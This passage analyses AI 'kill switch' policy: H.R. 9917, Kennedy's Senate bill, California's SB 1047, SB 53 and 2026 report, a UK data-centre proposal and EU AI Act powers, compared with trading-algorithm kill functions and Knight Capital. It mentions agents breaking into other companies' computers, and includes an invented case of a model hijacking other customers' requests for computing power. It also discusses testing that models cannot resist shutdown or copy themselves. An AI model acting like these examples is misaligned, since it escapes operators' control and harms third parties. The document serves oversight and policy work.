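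The list also includes moving services that depend on the model to a backup or an earlier version. CISA would have to weigh the risk of such a measure itself disrupting critical infrastructure. Moving to an earlier version helps only if that version doesn't have the same fault, and in Tern's case somebody would have to check this during the emergency.

If CISA did leave graduated measures out, orders could become cruder. For example, DHS could still order Harbour to disable Tern's ability to write code, because an order may demand any proportionate action. But Harbour would have had no duty to build the means of doing so, and might only be able to bar individual customers or stop Tern altogether.

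### When a reselling cloud runs the model

Harbour can't log in to the cloud that resells Tern and runs its own copies of the model, so it matters which of the two companies the bill covers. No clause mentions resellers, so the answer depends on the definition of a covered company, which applies to whoever operates the model, sells access to it and earns enough from it.

A reselling cloud clearly operates the model and sells access, so whether the bill covers it depends on its revenue. Suppose customers spent $400 million on Tern last year through the channels Harbour runs and $300 million through the reselling cloud, which passed $200 million of that on to Harbour. The bill covers Harbour, whose gross revenue from Tern was $600 million, but not the cloud, whose gross revenue from Tern was $300 million, unless the revenue test also counts what the cloud earned from other developers' expensive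 models.

DHS could then send an order to Harbour but not to the reseller whose machines were running some of the copies. Harbour's duty to be able to stop inference of its covered technology could be read in two ways. If it covers Tern wherever the model runs, Harbour needs a contract that obliges the reseller to stop on request. If it covers only the copies Harbour operates, the reseller's copies could lawfully keep running. The first reading seems more sensible, because the second would leave an obvious gap in the bill.

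With slightly different numbers, the bill would cover neither company. If customers had spent only $250 million through Harbour's own channels, Harbour's revenue would have been $450 million, including the reseller's payments, and the cloud's would still have been $300 million. Customers would have spent $550 million on Tern in total, but neither company would have reached $500 million, so DHS could not have ordered either of them to do anything.

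A large cloud company that had $500 million in revenue from Tern would itself be covered. DHS would then need two orders, one to each company, to stop every copy. That may be the best arrangement, since each order would go to the people who can carry it out.

The definition also includes companies that operate "a system that incorporates" a covered model. A firm that sold $600 million of coding software built on Tern might qualify if its customers counted as getting access to Tern. It could stop its own software from sending requests to Tern, but it couldn't shut down Tern itself. CISA could resolve many of these cases in its yearly update, in which the bill requires it to consider how companies deploy their models.

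### Kennedy's bill in the Senate

Two months after the House bill appeared, Senator John Kennedy, a Republican from Louisiana, proposed the AI Emergency Button Act. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, discussed it alongside Bernie Sanders's proposal to ban superintelligence and a safety bill from Josh Hawley, and reported that senators expected none of the three to advance.

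On September 16, Kennedy asked for unanimous consent, which lets the Senate skip its usual steps if no senator objects. Rand Paul, a Republican from Kentucky, objected, according to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). His objection ended the attempt without a vote on the bill.

As Kennedy described the bill, anyone who wants to sell an advanced AI model in the United States would have to give it a kill switch, and the company, not the federal government, would decide when to use it. He described no way to compel a company that refused to use its switch, whereas H.R. 9917 would let DHS order the shutdown.

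Paul objected that an open-ended mandate could affect search engines and medical software, and asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into the analysis of drug prescriptions. He wanted a bipartisan committee to study the risks first. Kennedy refused because he thought another study would mean more delay. In The New York Sun's *Rand Paul Spikes Kennedy’s Bill To Mandate AI ‘Kill Switches’*, Kennedy calls a kill switch "basically an emergency shut-off" and his own bill imperfect but necessary.

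The House bill addresses part of Paul's objection, since its thresholds would exempt nearly all medical software. But they wouldn't protect a doctor whose prescription software ran on Tern, because an order to stop Tern would stop that software too, unless its maker could switch to another model.

### Where H.R. 9917 stands

On November 26, 2026, Broadband Breakfast reported that H.R. 9917 was in the House Homeland Security Committee and that it was unclear whether the House would vote on it before this Congress ends on January 3. Earlier that month, Lieu had told Bloomberg Government that Congress could pass the bill in the lame-duck session, the weeks between an election and the start of the next Congress. If Congress doesn't pass it by then, the bill lapses and its sponsors have to introduce it again.

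Congress showed little sign of hurry. In September, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) quoted sources who thought only a different bill, which Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were still drafting, had a chance of passing before 2027. In November, the committee that holds H.R. 9917 announced four other AI bills, according to ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats*. One of them, the AI INSIGHT Act, would help federal agencies track the AI agents on their own networks and shut them off if necessary. It deals with the customer's systems, which H.R. 9917 mostly does not address.

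Lieu's position will be stronger in January. House Democrats have elected him caucus chair, their fourth-highest post, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the party won at least 259 House seats in the November elections. A reintroduced bill would have a sponsor in the majority's leadership, and there would be time to fix the definitions.

H.R. 9917 has no clause overriding state law, so it would not stop states from writing their own shutdown rules. Broadband Breakfast reports that Lieu would reject a law that barred states from setting stricter AI standards than the federal ones. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act, a separate House bill on oversight of the most advanced models, would bar states from imposing new duties on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Lori Trahan, one of its two sponsors, has since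 outlined a version that would keep more protective state laws.

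## Shutdown rules and proposals in California, the UK and the EU

California's legislature passed a kill-switch mandate in August 2024, two years before Congress considered one. The mandate was part of SB 1047, a safety bill for the largest AI models, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed on September 29. In 2026 he asked state officials to reconsider several of the ideas he had rejected. A proposal in the UK Parliament targeted data centres. The EU already has a law that gives some stopping powers to customers and other such powers to its executive, the European Commission.

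### SB 1047

The bill covered models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, at a computing cost of more than $100 million. It based that cost on prices at the start of training, so a later fall in prices couldn't remove an existing model from its coverage. Under H.R. 9917, a later fall in prices could do so.

Before it began training a model, a developer had to be able to carry out a "full shutdown". According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the June version, *SB 1047* (2024), this meant "the cessation of operation" of the model's training, the model and all derivatives that the developer controlled. Derivatives included exact copies and lightly fine-tuned variants. Harbour would therefore have needed a way to stop Tern, the insurer's variant of Tern and the training run for Tern 2.

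A full shutdown didn't include deleting the model's weights, but the June version of the bill let California's Attorney General ask a court to order their deletion. The final bill, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, required developers to be able to carry out a full shutdown "promptly".

Much of the argument about the switch concerned open-weight models. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, said the requirement would kill open-source AI because developers can't control a model once they have released it. The committee's analysis had already said that the duty applied only to models that developers controlled. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) found the text less clear. A June 20 amendment limited the duty to derivatives "controlled by a developer", but the definition also listed "a covered model" without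 that limit, and one could read that as including a model that thousands of people had downloaded. The final amendments applied the limit to covered models too.

That change made it possible for developers to meet the requirement, but it also meant that the duty didn't cover stolen or published weights. It was also unclear whether Harbour "controls" the copies of Tern in a reselling cloud that it can't log in to. A court might have decided that a contractual right to have them stopped was enough to count as control.

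The bill placed a separate duty on companies that operate computing clusters, which are large groups of machines joined by fast connections. A cluster counted if it could be used to train AI and had a theoretical maximum of at least 10^20 operations per second. A cluster running constantly at that speed would reach the bill's training threshold of 10^26 operations in 10^6 seconds, or about eleven and a half days.

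In the June version, when a customer used enough computing power to train a covered model, the cluster's operator had to check who the customer was and be able to shut down any machines being used for the training. The final text extended the shutdown duty to machines used to operate models under the customer's control. The owner of any machines that Harbour rented for its own API would therefore have had the means to stop Tern if Harbour refused. The duty still didn't clearly cover the reselling cloud, which doesn't rent its machines to Harbour.

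SB 1047 would mainly have required developers to be able to shut down their models. No state official could have ordered a shutdown directly. In the June version, the Attorney General could ask a court to order one, but only in response to harm or an imminent threat to public safety. Developers also had to write down the conditions under which they would shut a model down themselves.

### What survived in SB 53

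In his veto message, Newsom accepted the need for safety rules but objected to a solution "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems. He appointed a group of experts, co-led by Li, to propose something better. TIME's *California AI Policy Report Warns of ‘Irreversible Harms’* describes the group's 53-page report, published in June 2025, which warned that the opportunity to govern AI effectively might not last indefinitely.

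SB 53 was the legislature's attempt to put the group's recommendations into law. It relied on transparency, requiring the largest developers to publish their safety plans without prescribing what the plans had to achieve. In July 2025, a committee proposed that developers also disclose whether they could still shut down a model under their control in a critical incident. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) called this "a disclosure requirement only". Harbour could have complied by disclosing that it had no way to stop Tern, though this might have prompted questions from its customers and the press.

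Within a year, California went from a bill that required a shutdown switch, to an amendment that would have made developers disclose whether they had one, to a law that requires neither. The enacted text in LegiScan's *CA SB53* requires a large developer to publish a framework that covers, among other things, how it identifies and responds to critical safety incidents. A developer may mention its shutdown procedure there, but it doesn't have to.

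SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, but only those involving deaths, injuries or the "materialization of a catastrophic risk", according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). An agent that breaks into another company's computers might meet none of these conditions. This became a problem in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their agents had done so.

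### Newsom's 2026 order and the state report

On September 18, 2026, Newsom signed an executive order on AI safety. The official announcement, *Governor Newsom issues executive order to accelerate independent oversight* (Governor of California, 2026), says the order "advances the creation" of a kill switch, but the order doesn't require one. It gave two state agencies until November 16 to recommend changes to the law. According to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight*, the order also asked experts to judge whether a mandatory switch would be technically feasible and effective.

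The order also went beyond SB 1047's shutdown duty. It raised the idea of having an independent organisation continually check that the switch worked, and of expanding the definition of a critical safety incident to include loss-of-control incidents such as the Hugging Face attack.

The state's Government Operations Agency produced the resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, in consultation with the Office of Emergency Services and four outside experts. The report recommends a kill-switch mandate that would require companies to develop verified protocols for shutting down their models and let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026).

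The protocols would go beyond closing a gateway to include stopping training, disabling autonomous agents and restricting access to systems, according to Al Bayan, an Emirati newspaper that covered the report in detail. Developers would have to prepare these measures with their cloud companies. Harbour would have to settle in advance whom to phone at the reselling cloud and what that person was authorised to do, which could shorten the slowest step of its Friday-night shutdown.

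Independent technical organisations would periodically test the protocols to check that a model couldn't resist being shut down or copy parts of itself to other servers. Checking only whether Harbour's engineers could set a target number to zero wouldn't require either test. The report treats the model itself as a possible obstacle to shutdown, which ordinary teardown procedures don't need to do.

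A shutdown order under California's proposal would require compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or of a serious risk that humans would lose control, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the threat and lift the order once the danger passed. The Office of Emergency Services would then investigate what happened and update its guidance. An appeal wouldn't suspend the order, but the developer could ask a court for a temporary injunction, which could end the order within days if the judge found the evidence weak.

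Developers would remain responsible for containing their own models, with the state as a backstop. Accounts differ on when the state would step in. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* says the power would apply when companies refuse to act, while Al Bayan says it would also apply when they are unable to. If Harbour tried to stop Tern but its reseller wouldn't cooperate, Harbour wouldn't have refused to act, so a law limited to refusals might leave the state without grounds for an order. Legislators could avoid this by covering failure as well as refusal, and by letting the state send orders to cloud companies.

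Officials also have to hear about a danger in time to act. Under the 15-day deadline for reporting critical incidents, a company could comply fully and still leave the state unaware of an emergency until it was over. The report would shorten that deadline to 48 hours, and Al Bayan gives a 24-hour deadline for imminent catastrophic risks. The June version of SB 1047 set a 72-hour deadline.

Another recommendation would let the state cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. Because this power would apply to development, the state could restrict Harbour's use of Tern to build Tern 2 while customers continued to use Tern.

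None of these recommendations is law. The report acknowledges that models already running on independent outside servers would be hard to disable, and it calls full shutdown a last resort. California's legislators could introduce bills from December 7, when they returned to Sacramento. Newsom leaves office in January, but his elected successor, Xavier Becerra, has said he intends to work with the legislature to turn the recommendations into law.

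### The UK proposal for data centres

In 2026, an amendment put forward in the UK Parliament proposed a government power over data centres. If an American company ignored British orders, the government could use this power to deal instead with the owner of a data centre in Britain, which has a known address and staff on site.

The main objection is that a service copied across several sites keeps running at the others when one closes. Tern runs in seven regions. If one were in London and the government closed the data centre there, requests from customers using a global endpoint would go to the other six, and those customers might notice only a slight delay. Harbour wouldn't have to do anything to get around the order, because its software would treat the closure like a power cut. Even if the government closed every data centre in Britain that ran Tern, people there could still reach copies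 abroad.

Closing a building could also cut off customers unconnected to Tern, because cloud companies rent machines in the same data centre to many customers. The order could take down a hospital's booking system, for example. The government could reduce the damage by ordering the operator to cut off only the machines that ran Tern. But the operator would need to know which machines those were, and a cloud company that only rents out machines may not know what its customers run on them.

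A power over buildings would be more useful when the work can't easily move. Training a very large model takes many machines with fast connections between them, and a developer may have only one site that can do it. If Tern 2 were training at a site in Britain, closing the site would stop the run. Harbour could resume only after finding enough machines elsewhere, which might take months. The power would also be useful against a model that somebody runs in a single place, including a stolen copy, if the government can find it.

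### The EU's two stopping powers

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, deals with stopping AI systems in two places. Article 14 covers high-risk systems, which are AI systems for certain sensitive uses, such as hiring or pricing health insurance, and AI that serves as a safety component in products such as machinery. The company that provides such a system must design it so that people can oversee it and, where appropriate and proportionate, interrupt it with a "stop" button or a similar procedure that brings it to a halt "in a safe state".

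The button is for the customer that uses the system. Suppose a software company uses Tern to build a program that sets health insurance premiums, and an insurer buys it. The software company has to provide a way to stop the program, and the insurer's staff decide when to use it. Pressing the button stops the program from setting premiums, ideally without leaving a policy half changed, but Tern keeps running for everyone else.

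Article 14 doesn't apply yet. The high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law postponed them (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, July 2026). They now start on December 2, 2027 for the sensitive uses the Act lists and on August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products.

The second power covers general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks and which other companies build into their products. Tern would be one. Under Article 93, the Commission may request that a provider restrict a model's availability on the market, withdraw it or recall it. The Commission can fine a provider that doesn't comply up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These enforcement powers have applied since August 2, 2026. Models that were on the market before August 2, 2025 have until August 2, 2027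 to meet the Act's requirements.

"Withdraw" and "recall" are product-law terms that fit hosted models awkwardly. The Act defines withdrawal of an AI system as preventing a system in the supply chain from being made available on the market, while recall includes taking it out of service or disabling its use. If the same meanings apply to models, Harbour might satisfy a withdrawal order by ending sales of Tern to new customers, and the Commission would need a recall to cut off existing ones. Both measures concern the EU market, so Harbour could comply by refusing European customers and continue to run Tern for Americans, even on machines in Ireland.

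This may be all the Commission needs to protect European customers from a model that gives dangerous answers. It would help much less against an agent that attacks European computers from a data centre in Texas, because the agent could do that even if it weren't sold in Europe.

### Comparing the designs

| Design | Who has to be able to stop the model | What allows an authority to force a stop | Is there a test of the switch? |
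|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, vetoed | The developer, and operators of computing clusters | A court order, after harm or under an imminent threat | Yearly outside audits of the safety plan, but no set drill |
| SB 53, in force | Nobody | Nothing in the law | No |
| California's 2026 report | The developer, in coordination with cloud companies | Compelling evidence of imminent catastrophe or serious risk of lost control | Yes, periodically and by independent organisations |
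| EU Article 14, from 2027 | The customer, using a stop function that the provider builds | Nothing in the article; the customer decides | The provider assesses the system before selling it |
| EU Article 93, in force | Nobody in advance; the provider must respond to a request | The Commission finds it necessary and appropriate | No |

These designs would work against different failures. An order to Harbour is enough if Harbour is willing to comply and can reach every copy. If Harbour refuses, the cloud company is the obvious choice to act instead, because it can cut off particular machines without closing a building. A customer's stop button helps when Tern works well in general but goes wrong in one insurer's program. It is also the only switch in the table that could stop the insurer's harness, which would also stop an agent that could otherwise move to a competitor's model.

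The triggers differ most before any harm has occurred. Suppose Harbour's engineers find in a review that Tern could help someone attack a power grid, and Harbour decides to keep selling it. H.R. 9917 wouldn't yet allow an order. California could act under its report's proposal if it had compelling evidence that the threat was imminent, and a court could have acted under SB 1047 on similar grounds. The Commission has the most freedom, because Article 93 doesn't require an emergency.

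A looser trigger lets an authority act sooner, but it also makes mistakes and abuse easier. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, a commentary for risk managers, argues that authorising a shutdown is easy, but knowing what evidence should trigger one is harder. Officials and developers could disagree about whether almost any real case involves "compelling evidence" of an "imminent" threat, strict as that wording sounds. For example, they could disagree about whether an agent that has broken into one company is about to break into another. California's legislators could resolve some of these disagreements by listing examples, as H.R. 9917 does for its loss-of-control scenarios, though no list will cover every case.

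Only California's report calls for regular outside tests of the shutdown. H.R. 9917 would require an audit only after a shutdown order. The EU's assessment for high-risk systems should show that a stop function exists when the product goes on sale, and providers may do the assessment themselves for most of the listed uses. That seems adequate for a stop button in an insurer's office, but it would be weak evidence that a hosted model can be shut down, because the provider might add a region or a reseller the following month.

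Even regular tests could miss a lot, depending on how the testers ran them. A full test would cut off every Tern customer, so Harbour would probably prefer to shut down one region or a spare copy. Neither would show whether the cloud provider that resells Tern can be reached on a Friday night. The testers' independence matters too. Rif Saurous, who works at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, told a state Senate hearing that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the developers they assess. The report suggests that state officials might assign the auditors so that companies no longer choose their own. California doesn't yet have the organisations to do this work, and under Newsom's order the state has until May 1, 2027 to publish the criteria for approving them.

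## Whether a legal duty adds anything to a switch that already exists

Developers already retire models and bar users without any law requiring them to be able to. This suggests a common-sense objection to H.R. 9917 and to other kill-switch mandates for hosted models:

1. The operator of a hosted model controls the machines that run it.
2. Stopping inference, cutting off users and limiting computing power are part of running the service, so the operator can already do all three.
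3. The operator has its own reasons to keep these controls working.
4. A duty to keep them therefore changes nothing, and all the law adds is the government's power to order their use.

Anyone who accepts this argument will worry less about what companies have to build than about what the government gains.

Few people dispute that operators control their own machines, though Harbour would still need its reseller to stop some copies of Tern. The remaining questions are whether everyday controls are good enough for an emergency, and whether companies have enough reason to maintain and use them.

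### Everyday controls in an emergency

The sponsors of H.R. 9917 reply that developers aren't required to keep the switch. When they introduced the bill, Ted Lieu's office said there was "currently no requirement" for developers to maintain a working ability to intervene. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, which supports the bill, said no law guarantees that companies can shut down a malfunctioning system.

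Both statements are about the law, and neither names a company that is unable to shut down a model it hosts. Harbour may be able to stop Tern even if no law requires it to have that ability. The lack of a legal requirement matters only if companies would otherwise let the ability decay, or never had it in a form that works under pressure.

Monique Bhargava, a technology lawyer at Reed Smith, says in TechTarget's *AI Kill Switch Act raises questions for CIOs* that existing technology doesn't necessarily have a kill switch, and that it is costly and "not a simple task to build this functionality into systems". She doesn't say which technology she means. Her claim is hard to believe about plain shutdown of a hosted model, given how many models Anthropic retired in 2026. It is more plausible about slowing a model down or disabling one of its abilities, and about products that other companies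 have built on a model.

A control can also work well for its usual purpose and fail in an emergency. Suppose Harbour's billing software cuts off customers who haven't paid. It runs once a night, handles one account at a time and skips large customers with special credit terms. In an emergency, Harbour would want to cut off every account within minutes, including the large customers, and nobody has tried to do that with this software. Harbour's update procedure replaces old copies of Tern gradually and keeps each one until its replacement works, so it may stall in a shutdown, when there is no replacement.

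Lieu (2026), in *AI is already too powerful. We need a kill switch*, lists jet skis among the machines that have kill switches. A jet ski rider can stop the engine with a button, and a safety cord clipped to the rider stops it if the rider falls into the water and can't reach the button. The cord would be redundant only if riders never fell off. This is a good reason to test a switch under realistic conditions.

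### The 2023 case for preparing in advance

The argument for preparing to withdraw a model in stages is nearly three years older than the bill. *Deployment Corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, recommended that developers of the most advanced models be ready to restrict them after release. These restrictions, which the report calls "deployment corrections", range from blocking one user to destroying the model.

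*Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) adopted the term "deployment corrections" and added that developers need thresholds for acting and continuous logging and monitoring. The bill in the US House of Representatives also uses the term, with "graduated deployment-corrections framework" in its main heading, and its measures overlap heavily with those in the 2023 report.

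| Type of correction in the 2023 report | Example | Treatment in H.R. 9917 |
|---|---|---|
| Restricting users | Block a person or group, or admit only approved customers | Companies must be able to suspend users |
| Limiting frequency | Cap the number of requests per hour | CISA must consider requiring it |
| Restricting capabilities | Filter out dangerous answers, or shorten the text a model can take in | CISA must consider requiring it |
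| Restricting uses | Ban high-stakes uses, or cut off a model's tools | Companies must be able to suspend a risky pattern of use |
| Shutdown | Withdraw the model, cut its power, destroy it, or bar its return until an independent review | Companies must be able to shut it down, but must preserve the weights after an order |

H.R. 9917 has no clause on ending an order or restarting a model, so DHS would have to decide case by case when to do either. The report recommends a process for deciding when a model may return, which would involve outside testers if possible and set a very high bar for any model that has proved capable of catastrophe.

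O'Brien and colleagues don't want to rely on testing before release, because some dangers appear only in use and others arise when people find ways to get more out of a model that is already on sale. In one of the report's invented cases, a company lets customers send more requests per hour. This makes long-running agents practical, and somebody uses them to destabilise a small country's government. The company then restores the old limit for everyone except customers such as emergency services.

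According to the German broadcaster DW, companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have agreed to show US authorities new AI tools before release. In theory, this could make a kill switch unnecessary for released products, but the agreement is voluntary, and a review before release can easily miss a danger that depends on what customers do later.

The report divides the work into preparation, monitoring, execution and recovery. Preparation includes deciding what should trigger a restriction, who may order it and what customers will use instead.

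Between 1 and 2 a.m., about 15 percent of a model's answers have nothing to do with the questions. A user has asked the model to develop an antiviral drug, and it is hijacking other customers' requests to get more computing power. Only about a tenth of the irrelevant answers reach a person who can mark them as unsatisfactory, so when their share rises to 30 percent, the complaint rate is only 3 percent.

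That is the limit the company has set, so access shuts off automatically for everyone except a small group of essential customers, who still get strange answers. By 5 a.m. the security team has concluded that there was a hack, but it doesn't yet know that the model is responsible. The chief executive is asleep. The team leader consults the company's written plan and shuts the model down without waiting for permission.

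An ordinary operator could cut the same access and stop the same copies as the company in the story. That company also has a number that triggers a partial shutdown and an employee who may order a full one at 5 a.m. without consulting the chief executive. Neither is hard to arrange, but both have to be in place beforehand.

O'Brien and colleagues expected that staff at AI companies would already know much of this. They noted that OpenAI had blocked access from Italy and had withdrawn a tool for detecting AI-written text because it wasn't accurate enough. But they weren't aware of existing tools that would suffice for a range of potential catastrophes. This is weak evidence about companies today, because it reflects what three outside researchers knew in 2023, and companies have had three years to improve.

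### When a company can stop but doesn't want to

Operators have reason to maintain their controls because they need to limit costs, block customers who don't pay and withdraw faulty updates. Mark Beall, president of the AI Policy Network, which supports H.R. 9917, says that developers who can shut down their agents will "win customers their competitors can't". If he is right, developers have a commercial reason to build good switches anyway, so his point is weak support for a legal requirement. TechTarget reports that some companies already ask AI vendors for kill-switch provisions in their contracts.

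But these customers mostly want to stop a vendor's product inside their own business. Their demands give Harbour a reason to let the insurer switch off its own use of Tern, but much less reason to prepare for a shutdown that affects everybody, which most customers would rather never happened.

A company with a working switch may also decide not to use it. The 2023 report lists the consequences of a shutdown: customers' products break, revenue stops, some customers permanently move to a competitor, and others may sue if their contracts don't allow the interruption. A cautious company takes these losses while less cautious competitors gain its customers.

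Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours because of its offensive output, and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days because it made things up. O'Brien and colleagues cite both as evidence that shutdown is a fairly ordinary response to a faulty model. But neither model had been available long enough for many other products to depend on it, and the researchers worry that companies will be less willing to withdraw models that many businesses rely on.

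A capability duty would do little to make a company more willing to use its switch. It would make every covered company pay to prepare, so none could gain an advantage by skipping the work. But Harbour would still lose customers if it stopped Tern while its competitors carried on. A mandate deals with an unwilling company through the shutdown order.

A government order could also help a company that is willing to interrupt service but afraid of being sued, because the order would probably strengthen its defence. The 2023 report suggests getting similar protection through contracts in which developers reserve the right to restrict a model and include exceptions to any uptime guarantee, so that they don't feel pressure to restore a dangerous model early.

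Finally, other people may need proof that a model has stopped. If Tern attacks a hospital's computers and Harbour announces that it has shut Tern down, the hospital can check that its own requests to Tern fail, but not whether Harbour is still running copies internally. An outside inspector could check that, but H.R. 9917 provides for an inspection only after a government order. If Harbour stopped Tern on its own initiative, the hospital would have to trust Harbour's announcement.

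### Thierer's "false baseline of safety"

Adam Thierer, who studies technology policy at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, thinks a mandate could make companies less careful. In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI*, he says regulation can create a "lowest common denominator" that everyone tries to meet and nobody tries to exceed. Companies could then satisfy the government with "a sort of false baseline of safety" instead of competing on safety.

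This could well happen under H.R. 9917, which requires no drills. Harbour's managers might turn down an engineer who asked for time to rehearse, because the company already complied with the law. Harbour's customers and the public might also trust the switch more than they should.

How bad this would be depends on how much companies do now. A minimum standard can reduce effort only at companies that already exceed it, and it raises effort at those that fall short. Thierer gives no evidence about how many AI developers are in each group. Bhargava expects companies to look beyond the legal minimum when their own risks are larger, as her clients do when they ask for contract provisions.

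Thierer's objection also doesn't fit well with the redundancy argument, because a capability duty that changes nothing can't make companies less safe. A critic can consistently argue that the duty adds only paperwork, which costs money without improving safety. But a critic who expects large costs has to explain where they would come from if every company already has the switch.

Reason compares H.R. 9917 to US drone rules, which it blames for years of approvals and paperwork that let China dominate the market. But the bill wouldn't require developers to get approval before releasing a model. Thierer's point that American law doesn't govern Chinese systems is stronger. US companies would have duties that some foreign competitors could avoid, although the $500 million revenue threshold would spare small American developers.

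The magazine also reports concerns that the bill is a "knee-jerk reaction" to the Hugging Face breach. The breach can't have been the reason the sponsors wrote the bill, because the draft on Lieu's website is dated July 13, before the breach became public. It may have affected when they introduced the bill, since they cited it in their later announcement, according to Virtualization & Cloud Review's *Just Before Hugging Face Breach, AI Kill Switch Bill Was Introduced* (2026).

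### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Stock trading is a useful test of the argument that a legal duty is redundant. Many firms trade with software that decides what to buy or sell, or how to send orders to the market. These firms have always been able to switch their software off, and they have a strong reason to do so when it malfunctions, because they can lose their own money very quickly.

Knight Capital, an American broker, lost more than $460 million this way on August 1, 2012. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the US Securities and Exchange Commission, describes how it happened.

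Knight had installed new code on its order router, the software that splits customers' orders and sends the parts to the market. The router ran on eight servers, and a technician missed one, which still had code that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused an on-off setting that had once activated the old code, so orders that reached the eighth server started the old code running. Knight had changed that code in 2005 without testing it, and it no longer detected when it had filled an order, so it kept sending more.

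Over 45 minutes, the router turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and had mistakenly sold about $3.15 billion of others. Its eventual loss was roughly $10 million for every minute the router ran.

Senior staff saw a large position building when the market opened but couldn't quickly tell where it came from. Knight stayed connected to the market while its technicians looked for the cause. The account that collected the unexplained trades had a $2 million limit, but Knight hadn't connected that limit to anything that could stop orders. One trading group had an automatic shutdown for some strategies, but the firm had no procedure for halting the router when it behaved abnormally, and none to guide staff through a major incident.

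Knight had the means to stop the router and eventually did. It lacked what O'Brien and colleagues list under preparation, such as a threshold that triggers a stop and a person instructed to stop first and investigate later. Harbour's orderly shutdown of Tern took 44 minutes, one minute less than Knight took.

Knight stood to lose its own money and still wasn't prepared, which suggests that self-interest isn't enough to keep a switch ready. An AI developer's incentive may be weaker, because much of the harm from a dangerous model could fall on other people.

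The Knight case is also a reason not to rely too heavily on a legal duty. A US rule already required brokers to have controls that limited the risks of their market access, to review those controls regularly, and to have the chief executive certify them every year. Knight had controls, reviews and a certificate, and the regulator found all three inadequate.

The SEC (2013) announced a $12 million penalty, less than 3 percent of what Knight had lost. This was the first time it had enforced the rule, so in 2012 no broker had paid a penalty for breaking it. The law firm WilmerHale, in *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC*, told other brokers to have controls that halt a system when it behaves abnormally.

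Thierer could find some support here too. In its review, Knight mostly listed its existing controls and checked that they worked as intended, when it should also have considered what would happen if the router malfunctioned. That is very close to a false baseline. But the rule required more than Knight did, so the problem was at least partly that nobody enforced it until after the loss.

### The EU's kill function for trading

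The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) is more specific about the switch. It requires a firm that uses trading algorithms to be able to cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders immediately, which it calls "kill functionality". The firm must also be able to identify which algorithm and which trader, desk or client is responsible for each order, since it can't cancel one algorithm's orders without knowing which they are.

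ESMA's *Kill functionality* (2017), guidance from the EU's markets regulator, allows a firm with several trading systems to use a mixture of switches and procedures instead of one button for all of them. But a single decision must be enough to withdraw every order at once.

Many of the other requirements are about keeping the switch ready:

- Compliance staff must always be able to reach the people who can use the kill function, or have direct access to it themselves.
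- Every year, the firm must test that its systems and controls, including the kill function, can withstand market stress. It does so with twice the highest number of messages and twice the highest trading volume of the previous six months.
- The tests must not affect live trading.
- Senior managers must approve the yearly report, and the firm must fix any deficiency it finds.
- A firm that buys or outsources its trading software remains fully responsible for following the rules.

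Similar rules for hosted models would require a lot of extra work from Harbour, even though it can already stop Tern. A single decision by its managers would have to stop both its own copies and the reselling cloud's. Its security staff would always need to know whom to call. Once a year, it would have to rehearse a shutdown on separate machines while sending them twice the usual peak of requests.

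These rules show that lawmakers can require firms to be ready to shut a system down even if they already have the basic ability to do it, but not that the requirement works. Neither the regulation nor the guidance measures whether firms with a kill function lose less money, and Knight's case doesn't test these rules because Knight was an American firm under a different one.

The kill function alone might not have helped Knight much either. Cancelling waiting orders does little good if the market fills most of them quickly and the router keeps sending more. Another part of the EU regulation fits the case better because it requires firms to develop and test their algorithms so they can be switched off when necessary in stressed markets.

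Enforcing such rules evenly is also hard. ESMA (2026) published a briefing for national regulators in February because their practices had diverged on several subjects, including testing and outsourcing. Firms run the yearly tests themselves, so the results would be weaker evidence to an outsider than the independent tests in California's proposal.

Trading is also an easier case in some ways. A trading firm can keep a list of the markets it sends orders to, but Harbour has no list of the programs that its customers' agents have started elsewhere. A model developer therefore probably needs more preparation than a trading firm, and rules copied from trading wouldn't require all of it.

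### Which parts are redundant

The argument that a legal duty is redundant is strongest against a duty that only requires developers to be able to shut a model down. Large developers can almost certainly stop inference and cut off users on the machines they run, and most would keep this ability without a law. The duty would matter mainly where the ability is incomplete, such as at resellers or for graduated measures, and where a company might let its procedures go out of date.

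A testing duty isn't redundant in the same way, because planned retirements don't show how well a switch works in an emergency. Supporters of H.R. 9917 can best answer the redundancy argument by saying that ordinary controls may fail in an emergency. This is awkward for them because the bill, unlike California's proposal, wouldn't make companies test for such failures.

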